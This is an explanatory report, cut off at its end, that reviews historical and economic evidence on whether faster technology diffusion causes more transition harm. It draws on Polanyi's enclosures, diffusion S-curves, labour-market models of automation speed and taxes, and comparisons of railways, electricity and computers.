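# Does the speed of a technology's spread predict how much harm its transition does?

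## What the question asks and where it came from

People often say that a new technology does more damage while it is being adopted if it spreads quickly. They reason that workers need years to learn another trade, towns need years to attract other employers, and legislatures need years to write rules for new hazards. A technology that takes forty years to spread leaves time for these adjustments, but one that takes ten may not. If they are right, a government could reduce the harm from a useful technology by slowing its spread, without giving it up. The argument is much older than computers and now comes up often in discussions of artificial intelligence.

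### Origins of the idea

The classic source for the question is Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944), a history of the rise of market economies. Polanyi's example was the enclosure of English farmland, in which landlords from the late fifteenth century fenced off open fields and commons that villagers had shared, and turned much of the land over to sheep. Polanyi accepted that this was economic progress. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as unenclosed land, and the wool supplied a growing textile industry, which employed some of the people who had lost their holdings. But enclosure also emptied villages and turned farming families into beggars. He argued that whether those families could recover depended mainly on "the relative rates of change and adjustment", meaning how fast they lost access to land compared with how fast other work became available.

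From the 1490s to the 1640s, the Tudor and early Stuart monarchs fought enclosure with laws and royal courts. Later historians called the effort futile because it failed to stop enclosure. Polanyi replied that a policy that fails to stop a change may still slow it, and that England escaped grave damage only because the Crown kept enclosure to a "socially bearable" pace.

His evidence that the Crown slowed enclosure is thin. He conceded that the laws never seem to have seriously obstructed it. Landlords packed juries with their own servants, and some escaped a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across the field. He also did not estimate how fast enclosure would have gone without the Crown. Such an estimate would be difficult. The Oxford case study *Enclosing the English Commons* (2022) points out that the records are inconsistent, many enclosures were informal understandings, and the chronology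 is hard to establish. Harriett Bradley, in *The Enclosures in England*, found that landowners went on converting arable land to pasture throughout the seventeenth century "with apparently unabated vigor", and she stressed exhausted soil where others had stressed the price of wool. If she was right, the pace depended a good deal on the condition of the land, whatever the Crown did.

Polanyi also assumed that Tudor England had no market system that could reliably move dispossessed villagers into new work. Hejeebu and McCloskey (2004), in *Polanyi and the History of Capitalism*, argue that market societies were everywhere before the nineteenth century, and that Polanyi admitted in old age that he had failed to sustain the opposite view. His hypothesis is still a good one, but the enclosures are a poor test of it, because with working markets some of the adjustment he credited to the Crown might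 have happened anyway.

The American sociologist William Ogburn had described a related problem in 1922, which he called "cultural lag". He argued that machines change first and the laws and customs for living with them change later, with a period of maladjustment in between. His main example was industrial accidents. He judged that by 1850–1870 American industry was injuring enough workers to justify compensation laws, but most states passed them only in the decade after 1910, about half a century later. *'The Machine Takes Our Jobs Away'* (Kim and Solovey, 2022) traces how closely his views on unemployment caused by machines were tied to this idea. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts that critics called the concept subjective, with some justification, because Ogburn had to decide for himself when the laws were due.

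Carlota Perez, an economist of innovation, extended the argument to whole economic eras. In *Technological revolutions, paradigm shifts and socio-institutional change*, she argues that a technological revolution comes every 50 or 60 years, and that firms reorganise around it faster than governments and other institutions do. The mismatch lasts two or three decades, during which unemployment spreads, qualifications lose their value, livelihoods disappear and the gap between rich and poor widens. Prosperity returns once institutions have caught up. Her theory explains why transitions cause harm, but it is much less useful for judging whether faster ones cause more, because she describes every revolution as following roughly the same timetable.

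### Terms

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users after it first becomes usable. Grubler's *Time for a Change* (1997) distinguishes it from invention and from innovation, which is the first commercial use. For nuclear power, the invention was Enrico Fermi's 1942 reactor in Chicago, which proved that a controlled nuclear reaction was possible. The innovation was the commercial reactor that began generating power at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1958. Diffusion was the spread of reactors after that, until they supplied about a fifth of American electricity some forty years later.

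Use of a new technology usually rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, which gives a graph shaped like a stretched letter S. The standard equation for this S-curve is the logistic:

$Y(t) = \dfrac{k}{1 + e^{-b(t - t_m)}}$

Here $Y(t)$ is the amount of use in year $t$, $k$ is its eventual level, $t_m$ is the year in which use reaches half that level, and $b$ sets how steeply use rises. In this report, diffusion speed means how quickly use rises once it has begun. It is usually measured by the number of years use takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual level, which equals $\ln(81)/b$, or about $4.4/b$.

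Adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given place, and it is separate from the speed of spread. A longer lag shifts the whole adoption curve to the right but doesn't necessarily change its slope. For example, a country can first use a technology eighty years after its invention and then adopt it widely within fifteen years.

Simple counts of adopters miss depth of use, which is how much of an adopter's work or life the technology changes. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) notes that such counts treat a company the same way whether one employee uses the technology or all of them do. It also reports that when researchers fitted S-curves to measures that include intensity of use, the curve fitted badly in 2,084 of 3,921 pairings of a technology with a country. A 10-to-90 figure therefore depends heavily on what is counted.

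The speed of spread is hardest to define for a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example, and its uses spread at different speeds. Perez observes that household cookers and refrigerators took decades to reach nearly every home, while electric can openers reached most of their buyers within a few years.

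Transition harm is the loss people suffer while a society adjusts to a new technology, including lost earnings, unrest, deaths and financial collapse. A weaver who goes three years without wages before finding other work has suffered transition harm. The term excludes permanent effects, such as exhaust from cars once they are in general use. Severity combines how many people the transition harms, how badly and for how long.

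### Why a fair test needs technologies of equal power

Suppose a technology eventually displaces a million workers by taking over their jobs or trades. If displacement follows an S-curve, the worst year comes at the midpoint, where the slope is $kb/4$. Substituting the value of $b$ gives a worst-year displacement of about 1.1 times the eventual total, divided by the 10-to-90 time in years, so yearly disruption is roughly the total displaced multiplied by the speed of displacement.

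Suppose also that retraining, hiring and public institutions can together move 50,000 displaced people into new jobs each year. This number is the society's adjustment capacity. Whenever more people than this are displaced in a year, a backlog of people without work builds up.

| Workers eventually displaced | Years from 10 to 90 percent | Displaced in the worst year | Largest backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
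| 1 million | 40 | 27,000 | none |
| 1 million | 10 | 110,000 | 307,000 |
| 4 million | 40 | 110,000 | 1.23 million |

The two technologies that each displace a million people differ only in speed. The quick one leaves 307,000 people stranded at the worst point and the slow one leaves nobody stranded, which illustrates Polanyi's argument. The technology that displaces four million people spreads as slowly as the slow small one, but it strands four times as many people at its worst point as the quick one does. A historian with records of only the quick small technology and the slow large one would conclude that slow spread is more dangerous.

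Many historical comparisons mislead in that way because larger systems tend to take longer to spread. Grubler puts the 10-to-90 time at 31 years for American canals and 55 for railways, but the railway network grew to roughly ten times the length, so railway builders at their busiest added several times as many miles a year as canal builders did. A fair test has to compare technologies of equal power or allow for the difference. The calculations above also hold adjustment capacity fixed. In practice, it may rise when many people need help, or fall when a whole region loses its employers at once.

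### Three rival answers

One answer is that speed itself does harm. If the same technology spreads faster under the same institutions, more people will lose their work before other jobs are available to them. A slow transition also lets older workers stay in their trade until they retire while young people train for something else. On this view, pacing (deliberately slowing or staging adoption) should reduce the severity of the harm even if the technology's eventual use is the same.

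Other writers think the harm depends mainly on the kind of technology and the institutions around it, and that speed matters little. A machine that rewards skills close to those workers already have may spread quickly and ruin few of them, while one that makes a seven-year apprenticeship worthless will hurt the people who served it almost regardless of how fast the machine spreads. As for institutions, Perez points out that Keynesian democracy, fascism, socialism and the state-led development of poorer countries all used the same methods of mass production, and those systems treated their people very differently.

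Perez also describes institutions that resist change except under critical pressure, which builds only after a technology has spread widely. If she is right, slowing the spread might not give institutions more time to prepare, because it might postpone the reforms along with the damage. Ogburn's accident figures are consistent with this, since American industry grew over many decades and legislatures acted only after most of that time had passed.

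Causation may also run backwards, because whatever makes adjustment painful also slows the spread. People who stand to lose a lot resist, and so do managers whose experience is in the old methods. In 1830 English farm labourers attacked threshing machines, and Grubler finds that the attacks spread in about two weeks. He argues that such opposition weeds out technologies a society will not tolerate and pushes makers to improve others. The technologies that spread fast would then mostly be the ones that threatened few people. Historical records could show no link between speed and harm, or even more harm from slow technologies, even if speeding up any one technology would have hurt more people. Finding no link in a raw comparison is therefore weak evidence that speed is harmless.

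### What each kind of study can measure

Whole technologies, such as the car and electricity, spread at very different speeds. But they also differ in size, period and the skills they affect, so comparing them makes it hard to isolate the effect of speed. Only a few dozen cases are well documented.

Comparisons between countries can hold the technology roughly constant. In the 1960s, Mancur Olson and Samuel Huntington made arguments of this type that linked rapid economic and social change to political instability. But countries that change at different speeds usually also have different institutions, and unrest can slow growth as well as result from it. Records of individual workers measure the harm most directly, because they can show a person's earnings for years after a trade disappears. They omit people who never entered the trade because it was shrinking, and trades that vanished quickly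 may have differed in many other ways from those that faded slowly.

Much of the best historical evidence comes from staggered rollout studies, which compare places that a technology reached earlier with places it reached later. Suppose one town got a railway in 1850 and a similar town got one in 1860. If wages or riots differ between them in 1855, and the towns would otherwise have developed alike, the railway is the likely cause. This comparison measures the effect of the railway's arrival but not the effect of how fast its use spread, because merchants in both towns may have moved their freight onto it at the same rate, ten years apart. In the logistic equation, the towns would then have different values of $t_m$ but the same $b$.

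To measure the effect of speed, a researcher needs towns where use of a technology rose to the same eventual level at different rates, say over five years in one town and twenty in another. The reason for the difference must not itself affect the harm. A town with many well-organised carters might adopt the railway slowly and suffer badly from it, but the slowness would not have caused the suffering.

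There are few suitable cases. Comin and Mestieri plot electricity production in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Kenya and remark that the lines look like a single curve moved sideways and downwards. Countries that fit this pattern differ in when a technology arrived and how much of it they use, but the speed at which use rose varies little independently of these. Speed does vary in Grubler's data on the car, but not independently, since countries that began later took up the car faster and were heading for fewer cars per person.

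## Economic models of fast and slow transitions

In the backlog table above, every displaced worker waits in a queue for a place. Real workers can give up, and a firm that expects to profit from automating has no particular reason to wait until the queue clears. Economists have built models that allow for both. Modellers can also change the speed of adoption alone, which lets them compare the same technology arriving in the same society at two speeds. Historical cases rarely allow that comparison.

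These models are limited because nobody observed the fast or the slow transition they compare. Economists calibrate them by choosing parameters that reproduce a few measured facts, such as the share of displaced workers who stop looking for work, and then calculate what would happen at other speeds. The results show how speed could cause harm and, if the assumptions are right, roughly how much.

### The same automation at two speeds

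Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, fixes the amount of work that a technology eventually takes over and varies only how soon that happens. In his main scenario, the technology ends up doing 35 percent of the work that people did before it arrived. Adoption is 10 percent complete at the start and then follows the logistic curve:

$\dfrac{da}{dt} = \kappa\, a\,(1-a)$

Here $a$ is the share of eventual adoption that has already happened, and $\kappa$ is the speed, the same quantity as $b$ in the earlier equation. Adoption displaces workers in proportion, so the share of the workforce that loses its work each year is

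$\Phi = 0.35\,\kappa\, a\,(1-a)$

As in the earlier example, displacement peaks at the midpoint of adoption, here at $0.35\,\kappa/4$ a year.

Levy Yeyati compares a slow path, with a speed of $\kappa = 0.30$, to a fast one, with $\kappa = 1$. Going from 10 to 90 percent takes $\ln(81)/\kappa$ years, which is 14.6 years on the slow path and 4.4 on the fast one. Displacement peaks at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year on the slow path (0.35 × 0.30 / 4) and about 8.8 percent on the fast one (0.35 × 1 / 4). Total displacement from the starting date onward is 31.5 percent of the workforce on both paths.

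Displaced workers then enter what Levy Yeyati calls adjustment, in which they retrain, search or earn new credentials. The number who complete it each year is

$M = Z\left(1 - e^{-\rho_0 U/Z}\right)$

where $U$ is the number of people in the queue, $Z$ is the most the system can place in a year, and $\rho_0$ is the rate at which workers would finish if there were no crowding. He sets $\rho_0$ at 1.26 a year, or about nine and a half months per person, using American records of federally funded training. In the main scenario $Z$ is 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, equal to peak displacement on the slow path.

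In a workforce of 100 million, this system can place at most about 2.6 million people a year. With a million people in the queue, it places a million a year, so the typical wait is about a year. With ten million in the queue, it still places only 2.6 million a year, so the typical wait is nearly four years.

Workers in the queue occasionally get the chance to leave the labour force with some support, through disability insurance in mid-career or retirement at older ages. They compare that option with the value of staying, which depends on how soon they are likely to get a new job and what it will pay. Faster adoption lowers the value of staying because it lengthens the queue and sends retrained workers into the remaining occupations at around the same time, which temporarily pushes down wages there. More workers therefore leave when they get the chance.

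| Workforce of 100 million | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 10 to 90 percent of adoption | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Workers displaced during those years | 28 million | 28 million |
| Most the system could place during those years | 38 million | 11.5 million |
| Displaced over the whole transition | 31.5 million | 31.5 million |
| Share of the displaced who leave the labour force for good | 8% | 26% |
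| Number who leave for good | 2.5 million | 8.2 million |

On the slow path, the system has room for everyone over the main part of the transition, though some people still have to wait. On the fast path, it has room for well under half of them. In this example, the extra speed ends the working lives of 5.7 million people, even though the technology displaces the same number of workers on both paths.

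Of the two exit rates, only the 26 percent on the fast path is a result of the model. Levy Yeyati chose the parameters so that the slow path would match the 8 percent exit rate in a January 2024 survey of displaced American workers. That survey recorded people's status on one date, so it cannot show whether those who had left stayed out. He set how strongly workers respond to worse prospects using evidence from 2007–11 that ten extra weeks of unemployment benefit made the long-term unemployed slightly less likely to stop looking for work. By his formula, those ten weeks were worth roughly a month's pay. The fast path involves waits of years, so the 26 percent depends on extrapolating from the response to a small change to a much larger one.

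### How large a gain would justify the faster path

Faster adoption also benefits society by raising productivity sooner. Levy Yeyati therefore calculates how much the technology must raise output per worker, once adoption is complete, for the fast path to be worth its extra costs. The required increase is 12.0 percent if only market output counts. About 8.1 percentage points of that make up for the work lost when people leave the labour force, and 3.8 points make up for time spent in adjustment.

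The required gain falls to 7.2 percent if time outside work has value. In experiments, job applicants valued time away from a full-time job at about 58 percent of the job's pay. Levy Yeyati credits those who leave with that amount, which reduces the cost of exits from 8.1 to 3.4 points. He gives no credit to people in the queue, reasoning that they are busy retraining or searching. The required gain is 9.5 percent if time away is valued at 30 percent of pay, and 6.1 percent if it is valued at 72 percent.

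For comparison, he uses three estimates of the productivity gain from AI: 1.4, 4.1 and 9.4 percent. Only the highest is large enough to justify the fast path on the welfare measure, and none is large enough on market output. The two larger estimates come from 2024 work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and predate much of the recent progress in AI. A more capable technology would bring a larger gain but would probably also displace more people. When the share of automated work rises from 25 to 45 percent, a factor of 1.8, the required gain rises from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, a factor of 2.6. A more powerful technology therefore needs a larger gain per displaced worker to justify the same speed.

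Retraining capacity matters about as much as the size of the technology, but its effect changes direction:

| Most workers the system can place a year, as a share of the workforce | Gain needed on the welfare measure | Gain needed on market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66% | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

Doubling retraining capacity from the main scenario cuts the required gain by more than half, because the system can then retrain many more displaced workers at once. Halving capacity raises the required gain. At that level, 24 percent of displaced workers give up when adoption is slow, compared with 45 percent when it is fast. If capacity falls further, the extra harm from fast adoption starts to shrink, because many of the workers who would give up under fast adoption also give up under slow adoption.

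A historical study that finds little difference between fast and slow transitions might have covered places where workers adjusted easily, or places where almost nobody could adjust at any speed. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of capacity. Levy Yeyati had none, even for the present-day United States, and treats $Z$ as a scenario. Federally funded training reached 37,119 displaced workers in the 2024 programme year, but most people find new work by other routes, so that number is weak evidence of the ceiling for the whole economy.

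The model also gives a reason why firms left to themselves may automate too fast. Displacing one more worker at the peak of the slow path causes losses equal to 2.51 years of average earnings. Of these, 1.22 years come from the worker's own transition and 1.29 fall on others in the queue, who wait longer or give up. Five years later, when the queue is shorter, others would lose only 0.46 years. A firm that automates at the peak bears none of the losses to others, so it may go ahead when waiting would have been better overall.

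### An older workforce

The ceiling on retraining depends partly on the age of the workers who need it. In the 2024 survey, 18 percent of displaced workers aged 55 to 67 had left the labour force, compared with 4 percent of those aged 20 to 34. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Old to Adjust*, builds this difference into a related model, in which older workers complete retraining at 60 percent of the rate of younger ones and are more likely to become discouraged. He finds that the best speed of adoption is lower when the displaced workers are older, and that a given increase in speed harms an older group more than a younger one.

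This holds even if a technology displaces young workers first, as some early evidence suggests AI does. Young workers may account for most of the early job losses while older workers account for a disproportionate share of the people who never return to work.

How much slower an ageing country should go is harder to say, because it depends on the cost assigned to each worker's exit from the labour force. In the ageing model, Levy Yeyati sets the cost of a year outside the labour force 50 percent higher for older workers and counts it indefinitely, even past the age when they would have retired. His November paper instead measures the cost by the earnings each person would still have had. In that paper's figures, workers aged 55 to 67 leave nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 54, but the loss from each exit is only about a third as large, so the two groups' losses from exit are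 almost the same. On this measure, the case for a slower pace in older countries rests more on the hardship of losing one's work late in life than on lost production.

### Workers who cannot borrow

In *Inefficient Automation*, Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi give another reason why firms might automate too fast. They consider a worker who has lost a job and expects to earn well again in a few years. The worker would like to borrow against those earnings, but lenders rarely accept a future job as security. The worker has to cut spending now, so a dollar today is worth far more to them than a dollar in five years.

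Firms make their decisions at the market rate of interest, which does not reflect how much workers who cannot borrow need income now. Suppose automating a plant takes $100 from its workers this year and returns $110 to them next year through better pay elsewhere. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a worker who could borrow would accept that trade. A worker who cannot borrow and has rent to pay might need $150 next year to make up for the lost $100. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, say that firms invest with the wrong discount factor, the number that converts future income into present value, and so automate too much.

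Beraja and Zorzi's argument concerns efficiency, so it doesn't require a government to care more about displaced workers than about anyone else. It does require that workers both move slowly into new jobs and lack access to credit. If they found new work at once, they would have no loss of income to cover, and if they could borrow freely, the loss would not make them so impatient. The argument doesn't depend on crowding or on workers giving up, so speed could do harm this way even in a country whose retraining system had room for everyone.

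### Taxing automation and slowing invention

Lehr and Restrepo start from the unfair distribution of a transition's costs. They divide jobs into groups that a new technology disrupts and groups that it doesn't. As the technology improves, it lowers wages in the disrupted jobs and raises them elsewhere. Workers leave disrupted jobs at a constant rate, and everyone ends up better off in the long run, but those who have not yet moved lose income in the meantime.

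They apply the model to American clerical, sales, production and transport jobs, many of which employers automated after the mid-1980s. In an earlier study, people who held such jobs in 1985 had fallen 16 percent behind comparable workers by 2007. To match that result, they have to assume that only 2.7 percent of workers move out of the disrupted jobs each year. At that rate, half would still be in them after about 26 years. In the model, newcomers who start in unaffected jobs also replace 2 percent of all workers each year. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar have studied this generational turnover in more detail.

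Lehr and Restrepo then derive the best tax on the technology at each date:

$\tau_t = \displaystyle\sum_x \frac{\ell_{x,t}\,w_{x,t}}{m_t}\left(\frac{\chi_{x,t}}{\bar\chi_t} - 1\right)\left(-\frac{\partial \ln w_{x,t}}{\partial \ln k_t}\right)$

The sum runs over the groups of jobs, $x$. The first factor is the group's total wages, $\ell w$, relative to spending on the technology, $m$. The middle factor is how much more an extra dollar is worth to that group than to the average person, and it is large when the group's members have had to cut their spending sharply. The last factor is the percentage by which the group's wage falls when use of the technology, $k$, rises by 1 percent. The tax is therefore high when many people are still stuck in the disrupted jobs, have lost a lot, and would gain from a pause, and it falls to zero as they leave those jobs.

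For routine jobs, the formula gives a tax of 7.5 to 10 percent between 1985 and 1995, which then declines. Across all scenarios, the tax ranges from 7 to 16 percent, depending on whether workers can borrow and whether they share the risk of being among the last to move. Without the tax, automation leaves disrupted workers 1 to 3 percent worse off over their lifetimes and others about 8 percent better off. The tax adds 2 to 4 percentage points for the disrupted workers, enough to turn their loss into a gain, and takes 1 to 2 points from the others. Where workers can save, the best policy blocks all automation for the first four or five years so that they can put money aside and start to move.

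Lehr and Restrepo also ask whether the country would have been better off if the technology itself had improved more slowly. Halving the rate of improvement while keeping the final level the same lowers welfare by 0.42 percent, even with no tax in place. In a parallel calculation for Chinese import competition, slower improvement by Chinese exporters lowers American welfare by 0.05 percent.

These results are consistent because a tax raises money that the government can pay out to households, while slower invention does not, even though both delay automation and protect wages. Suppose firms use 1,000 machines that cost $100 each. A 1 percent tax raises the price to $101 and deters only the buyers who would have saved less than $1 per machine, so the government collects almost $1,000. If slower progress instead means that each machine costs $101 to build, firms face the same price and workers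 get the same protection, but the extra dollar per machine is spent on materials and effort and can't be paid out to households.

A small tax therefore protects workers at very little cost to the economy, while slower progress makes every machine in use more expensive. If the government already sets the best possible tax, faster invention always raises welfare in this model, because the government could reproduce the slower path by taxing more. Without the tax, slower invention could help in principle, particularly if workers moved slowly, had to cut their spending deeply, and faced rapid advances at the start. Slower invention did not help in either American case under Lehr and Restrepo's numbers.

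Their results support slowing the adoption of an existing technology, at least when the proceeds stay in the economy, but not slowing invention. A rule that delays adoption by making firms spend money on otherwise useless procedures would have much the same defect as slower invention.

Lehr and Restrepo do not contradict Levy Yeyati either. In their model, workers move at the same rate however many others are trying to move, so a sudden wave causes no crowding. They describe crowding as an important further reason for gradual change but leave it out of their calculations. Including it would strengthen the case for the tax and might change the finding that slower invention brings no gain.

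### Colombia's trade reform

Lehr and Restrepo also apply the model to a case in which a government chose the speed. In 1990 Colombia, under President César Gaviria, began opening one of the more protected economies in Latin America to imports. Effective tariffs, which include surcharges and other barriers, had reached about 75 percent on manufactured imports. By 1992 they had fallen by 45 percentage points on average, and imports rose from 10 percent of national income in 1989 to 15 percent in 1993. Opening to imports resembles adopting a technology because it provides a cheaper way to obtain goods that local workers had been making.

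They conclude that the reform was too fast. On their best path, tariffs would still have dropped sharply at first, to between 6 and 14 percent above their long-run level, and then declined slowly. They would still have been 1 to 5 points above that level in 2020. The actual reform raised the welfare of most workers by 2.4 percent and lowered that of workers in newly exposed jobs by 10 to 12 percent. The gradual path would have reduced those losses by 1 to 2 percentage points and lowered everyone else's welfare by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

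The exposed workers made up only 3.4 percent of the workforce, so a small cost to everyone else adds up to a substantial sum. Going slower would have lowered Colombia's total income, so the argument for it depends on the premise that extra money does more good for someone who has just lost much of their income than for someone who has not. Many people would accept that premise, but Levy Yeyati makes a different claim, that excessive speed can also reduce total output.

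The conclusion also depends on how quickly workers could move. Lehr and Restrepo estimate a rate of 3 percent a year, based on how much wages fell in industries that lost protection. The actual speed of the reform would have been right if workers had moved at 20 percent a year, so the estimate could be well off without changing the conclusion. But a slower reform is better only if the government can keep to it, which the model does not take into account. Gaviria's government had planned a gradual reform, but moved quickly because it worried that firms would not believe in the plan and that opponents would stop it halfway.

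### What happens when the assumptions change

Levy Yeyati's results depend heavily on the assumption that speed does not change the total number of workers displaced or the amount of other work available to them. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), an earlier version of the paper from February, allows for the new kinds of work that technologies create, which appear at their own speed. If enough of this work appears quickly, wages hold up, fewer workers give up, and the best speed of adoption rises. Fast adoption may also make the new work appear sooner, since it raises profits and gives firms a reason to reorganise. Levy Yeyati leaves that possibility to later research, and it could weaken his conclusion considerably.

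The February version also claimed that there is a single best speed and that firms will always exceed it, given a high enough social cost for each person who leaves work for good. In November, Levy Yeyati compared particular pairs of speeds and made no claim about the best path overall. The November result is easier to defend because the February one depended on a cost that he had to choose.

The February model also shows how wage statistics can hide the damage. Fast adoption at first lowers wages in the jobs that retrained workers enter. In the model's example, those wages are higher than under slow adoption after about 33 years, because so many people have left the labour force that employers have fewer workers to choose from. The fast transition would then look better to anyone who considered only the wages of people in work.

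The model so far assumes that retraining capacity is fixed. If capacity instead grows by 5 percent a year, the productivity gain needed to justify the fast path falls only from 7.2 to 6.5 percent, because the fast transition is mostly over in 4.4 years, when capacity has risen by about a quarter. Doubling capacity at the outset lowers the required gain to 3.4 percent. Building capacity in advance therefore helps much more than expanding it in response at anything like 5 percent a year. Levy Yeyati also solves the model for a system that expands in proportion to the queue, as a government might attempt in an emergency, so that crowding never slows anyone down. Time spent in adjustment then adds only 0.4 percentage points to the gain needed on market output, instead of 3.8.

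Insurance matters most in the other two models. If displaced workers could borrow freely, Beraja and Zorzi's reason for slowing automation would disappear, but Lehr and Restrepo's would remain. Lehr and Restrepo still find a best initial tax of about 7 percent when workers can borrow and can share the risk of moving late, because a loan spreads a loss over a lifetime but does not replace the lost income. Only payments aimed at the people the technology displaced would remove the case for the tax. A government that could make such payments would do better to compensate those people and let the technology spread.

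Broad programmes are a weaker substitute, since they also pay people whose incomes are low for other reasons and reduce the incentive to work. When Lehr and Restrepo let the government raise income taxes to fund more generous support, the government makes very little use of this option, and the best tax on automation hardly changes. Accounting for the existing American safety net makes that tax smaller and shorter-lived. Targeted programmes have a poor record so far. Payments from the United States programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade rise by less than one cent for every dollar of earnings lost to trade.

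## Comparing whole technologies by speed and disruption

Each technology has spread only once, so historical evidence about whole technologies has to come from comparing different ones, such as electricity and the computer, to see whether those that spread faster caused more disruption. This requires a measure of speed that works for both railways and websites, and a measure of disruption that means the same thing in 1890 as in 1990.

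### How long technologies take to arrive

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 166 countries began using 15 technologies of the past two centuries. On average, a country began using a technology 45 years after its invention. This delay was shorter for newer technologies, falling by about four years for every ten years later a technology was invented, according to Comin and Mestieri's summary of the trend.

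Records often begin some time after a technology arrives, so these economists infer the arrival date from the way use grows afterwards. In simplified form, they assume that use follows

$y = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t - \tau - D)$

Here $y$ is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year $t$, $\tau$ is the year of invention and $D$ is the adoption lag, so $t - \tau - D$ is the number of years since the technology arrived. The growth rate of use is $\beta_2 + \beta_3/(t - \tau - D)$, which is very high at first and then falls towards $\beta_2$. If growth in electricity use is still slowing sharply in one country and has almost stopped slowing in another, electricity probably reached the first country later. $\beta_1$ moves the whole curve up or down. Richer countries buy more of most things, so $\beta_1$ has to be adjusted for income before it shows the country's long-run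 depth of use.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, applied the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries. Their trend lines imply a typical adoption lag of about 37 years in Western countries and 79 years elsewhere for a technology invented in 1820, and about 11 and 14 years for one invented in 1983. Poorer countries have therefore almost caught up in how soon they start using a technology, but they have fallen further behind in how much they use it. In an example from an earlier draft (Comin and Mestieri Ferrer, 2013), steam and motor ships reached Indonesia 131 years later than Britain, while personal computers reached Vietnam only 11 years later than the United States. But relative to the size of their economies, Britain used about 2.5 times as much of this shipping as Indonesia, and the United States used about five times as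 many computers as Vietnam.

None of these figures measures diffusion speed. Comin and Mestieri estimate $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ mainly from American, British and French records and apply the same values everywhere, so in their model every country follows the same growth path once a technology arrives. When they tested this assumption, they could not detect a difference between a country's own curve and the shared one in 94 percent of cases, although a short or noisy series would pass that test too. When economists in this line of research write that newer technologies spread faster, they mostly mean that countries start using them sooner.

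Other evidence suggests that the spread itself has also accelerated. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. Comin and Mestieri also cite Cox and Alm, who found that the time a product took to reach a quarter of its potential users in the United States fell during the twentieth century. Most of the products Cox and Alm studied were household goods.

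The trend towards shorter lags has exceptions. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the estimates to 31 technologies and found an average lag of two years for 4G mobile networks, but 37 years for electric cars and 56 for solar power. The long lags are partly due to the choice of starting date, since they count electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype and solar power from a 1954 Bell Labs cell. Their mobile figures, on the other hand, count everyone within range of a signal, including people without a phone.

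### Four technologies on several measures

The estimates cover railways, electricity and the internet, but not printing, because the data begin with spinning machinery invented in 1779, more than three centuries after Gutenberg's press.

| Technology | Counted from | Average wait before countries began using it | Later spread in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | about 1450 | no comparable estimate | no comparable estimate |
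| Railways | 1825 | 73–78 years (passenger service) | 55 years from 10 to 90 percent of final network length |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47–49 years | nearly 70 percent of homes by 1929 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | home computers spread about as fast as electricity had |

The wait before first use was far shorter for the internet than for electricity, and shorter for electricity than for railways. The waits come from Comin and Mestieri and from Fink and colleagues, and the 55 years for railways comes from Grubler. The figures on American homes come from Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005). Their paper, *General Purpose Technologies*, compares electrification with information technology as a whole, including computers and software. It dates each technology's arrival to the year it reached 1 percent of use in the typical industry, 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. Counted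 from those years, electric service and personal computers spread through American homes at about the same pace.

The ranking changes again when depth of use in business replaces access at home:

| Measure | Electricity | Information technology |
|---|---|---|
| Share of homes | nearly 70% after 35 years | rose at about the same pace |
| Business adoption stopped accelerating | about 1905, after 11 years | about 1997, after 26 years |
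| Depth of use in business | just under 70% of power in the median manufacturing industry, after 35 years | under 10% of the total capital stock, after 32 years |
| Business adoption levelled off | about 1929 | still rising in 2003 |

The two measures of depth have different units, so the 70 percent and the 10 percent are not directly comparable. The timing is comparable, and electricity was clearly faster. It also spread more evenly, with manufacturing industries adopting it at roughly the same time, while a few sectors had invested heavily in computers by 1975 and others had barely started ten years later. The internet and the computer therefore look very fast judged by when people first had them, but rather slow judged by when firms reorganised their work around them.

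Businesses adopted computers surprisingly slowly, given how quickly computers became cheap. Relative to other consumer prices, electricity became about ten times cheaper over the twentieth century, while computing power became about 10,000 times cheaper in four decades. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that the falling price may have delayed adoption, since a firm that waited a year could buy a much better machine for the same money. They also think the main obstacle to home computers was the effort of learning to use them. The obstacles to electricity were more physical, such as running wires to farms and inventing useful appliances.

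How fast a technology seems to spread also depends on the starting date. In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) describe electricity's spread as slow because only 3 percent of American homes had electric light in 1899, twenty years after Edison's bulb, and only half of factory capacity ran on electricity in the early 1920s. Jovanovic and Rousseau start from 1894 and describe it as fast. Jovanovic and Rousseau could also have dated computers from 1952, when a mainframe predicted the winner of the presidential election, which would have made computers look even slower.

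### Occupational churn since 1880

Deming and colleagues measure disruption by occupational churn, the total change in the shares of employment held by different occupations. They sort American jobs into 20 groups, take each group's share of employment at the start and end of a decade, and add up the changes regardless of direction:

$C = \displaystyle\sum_{o} \left| s_{o,\,t+10} - s_{o,\,t} \right|$

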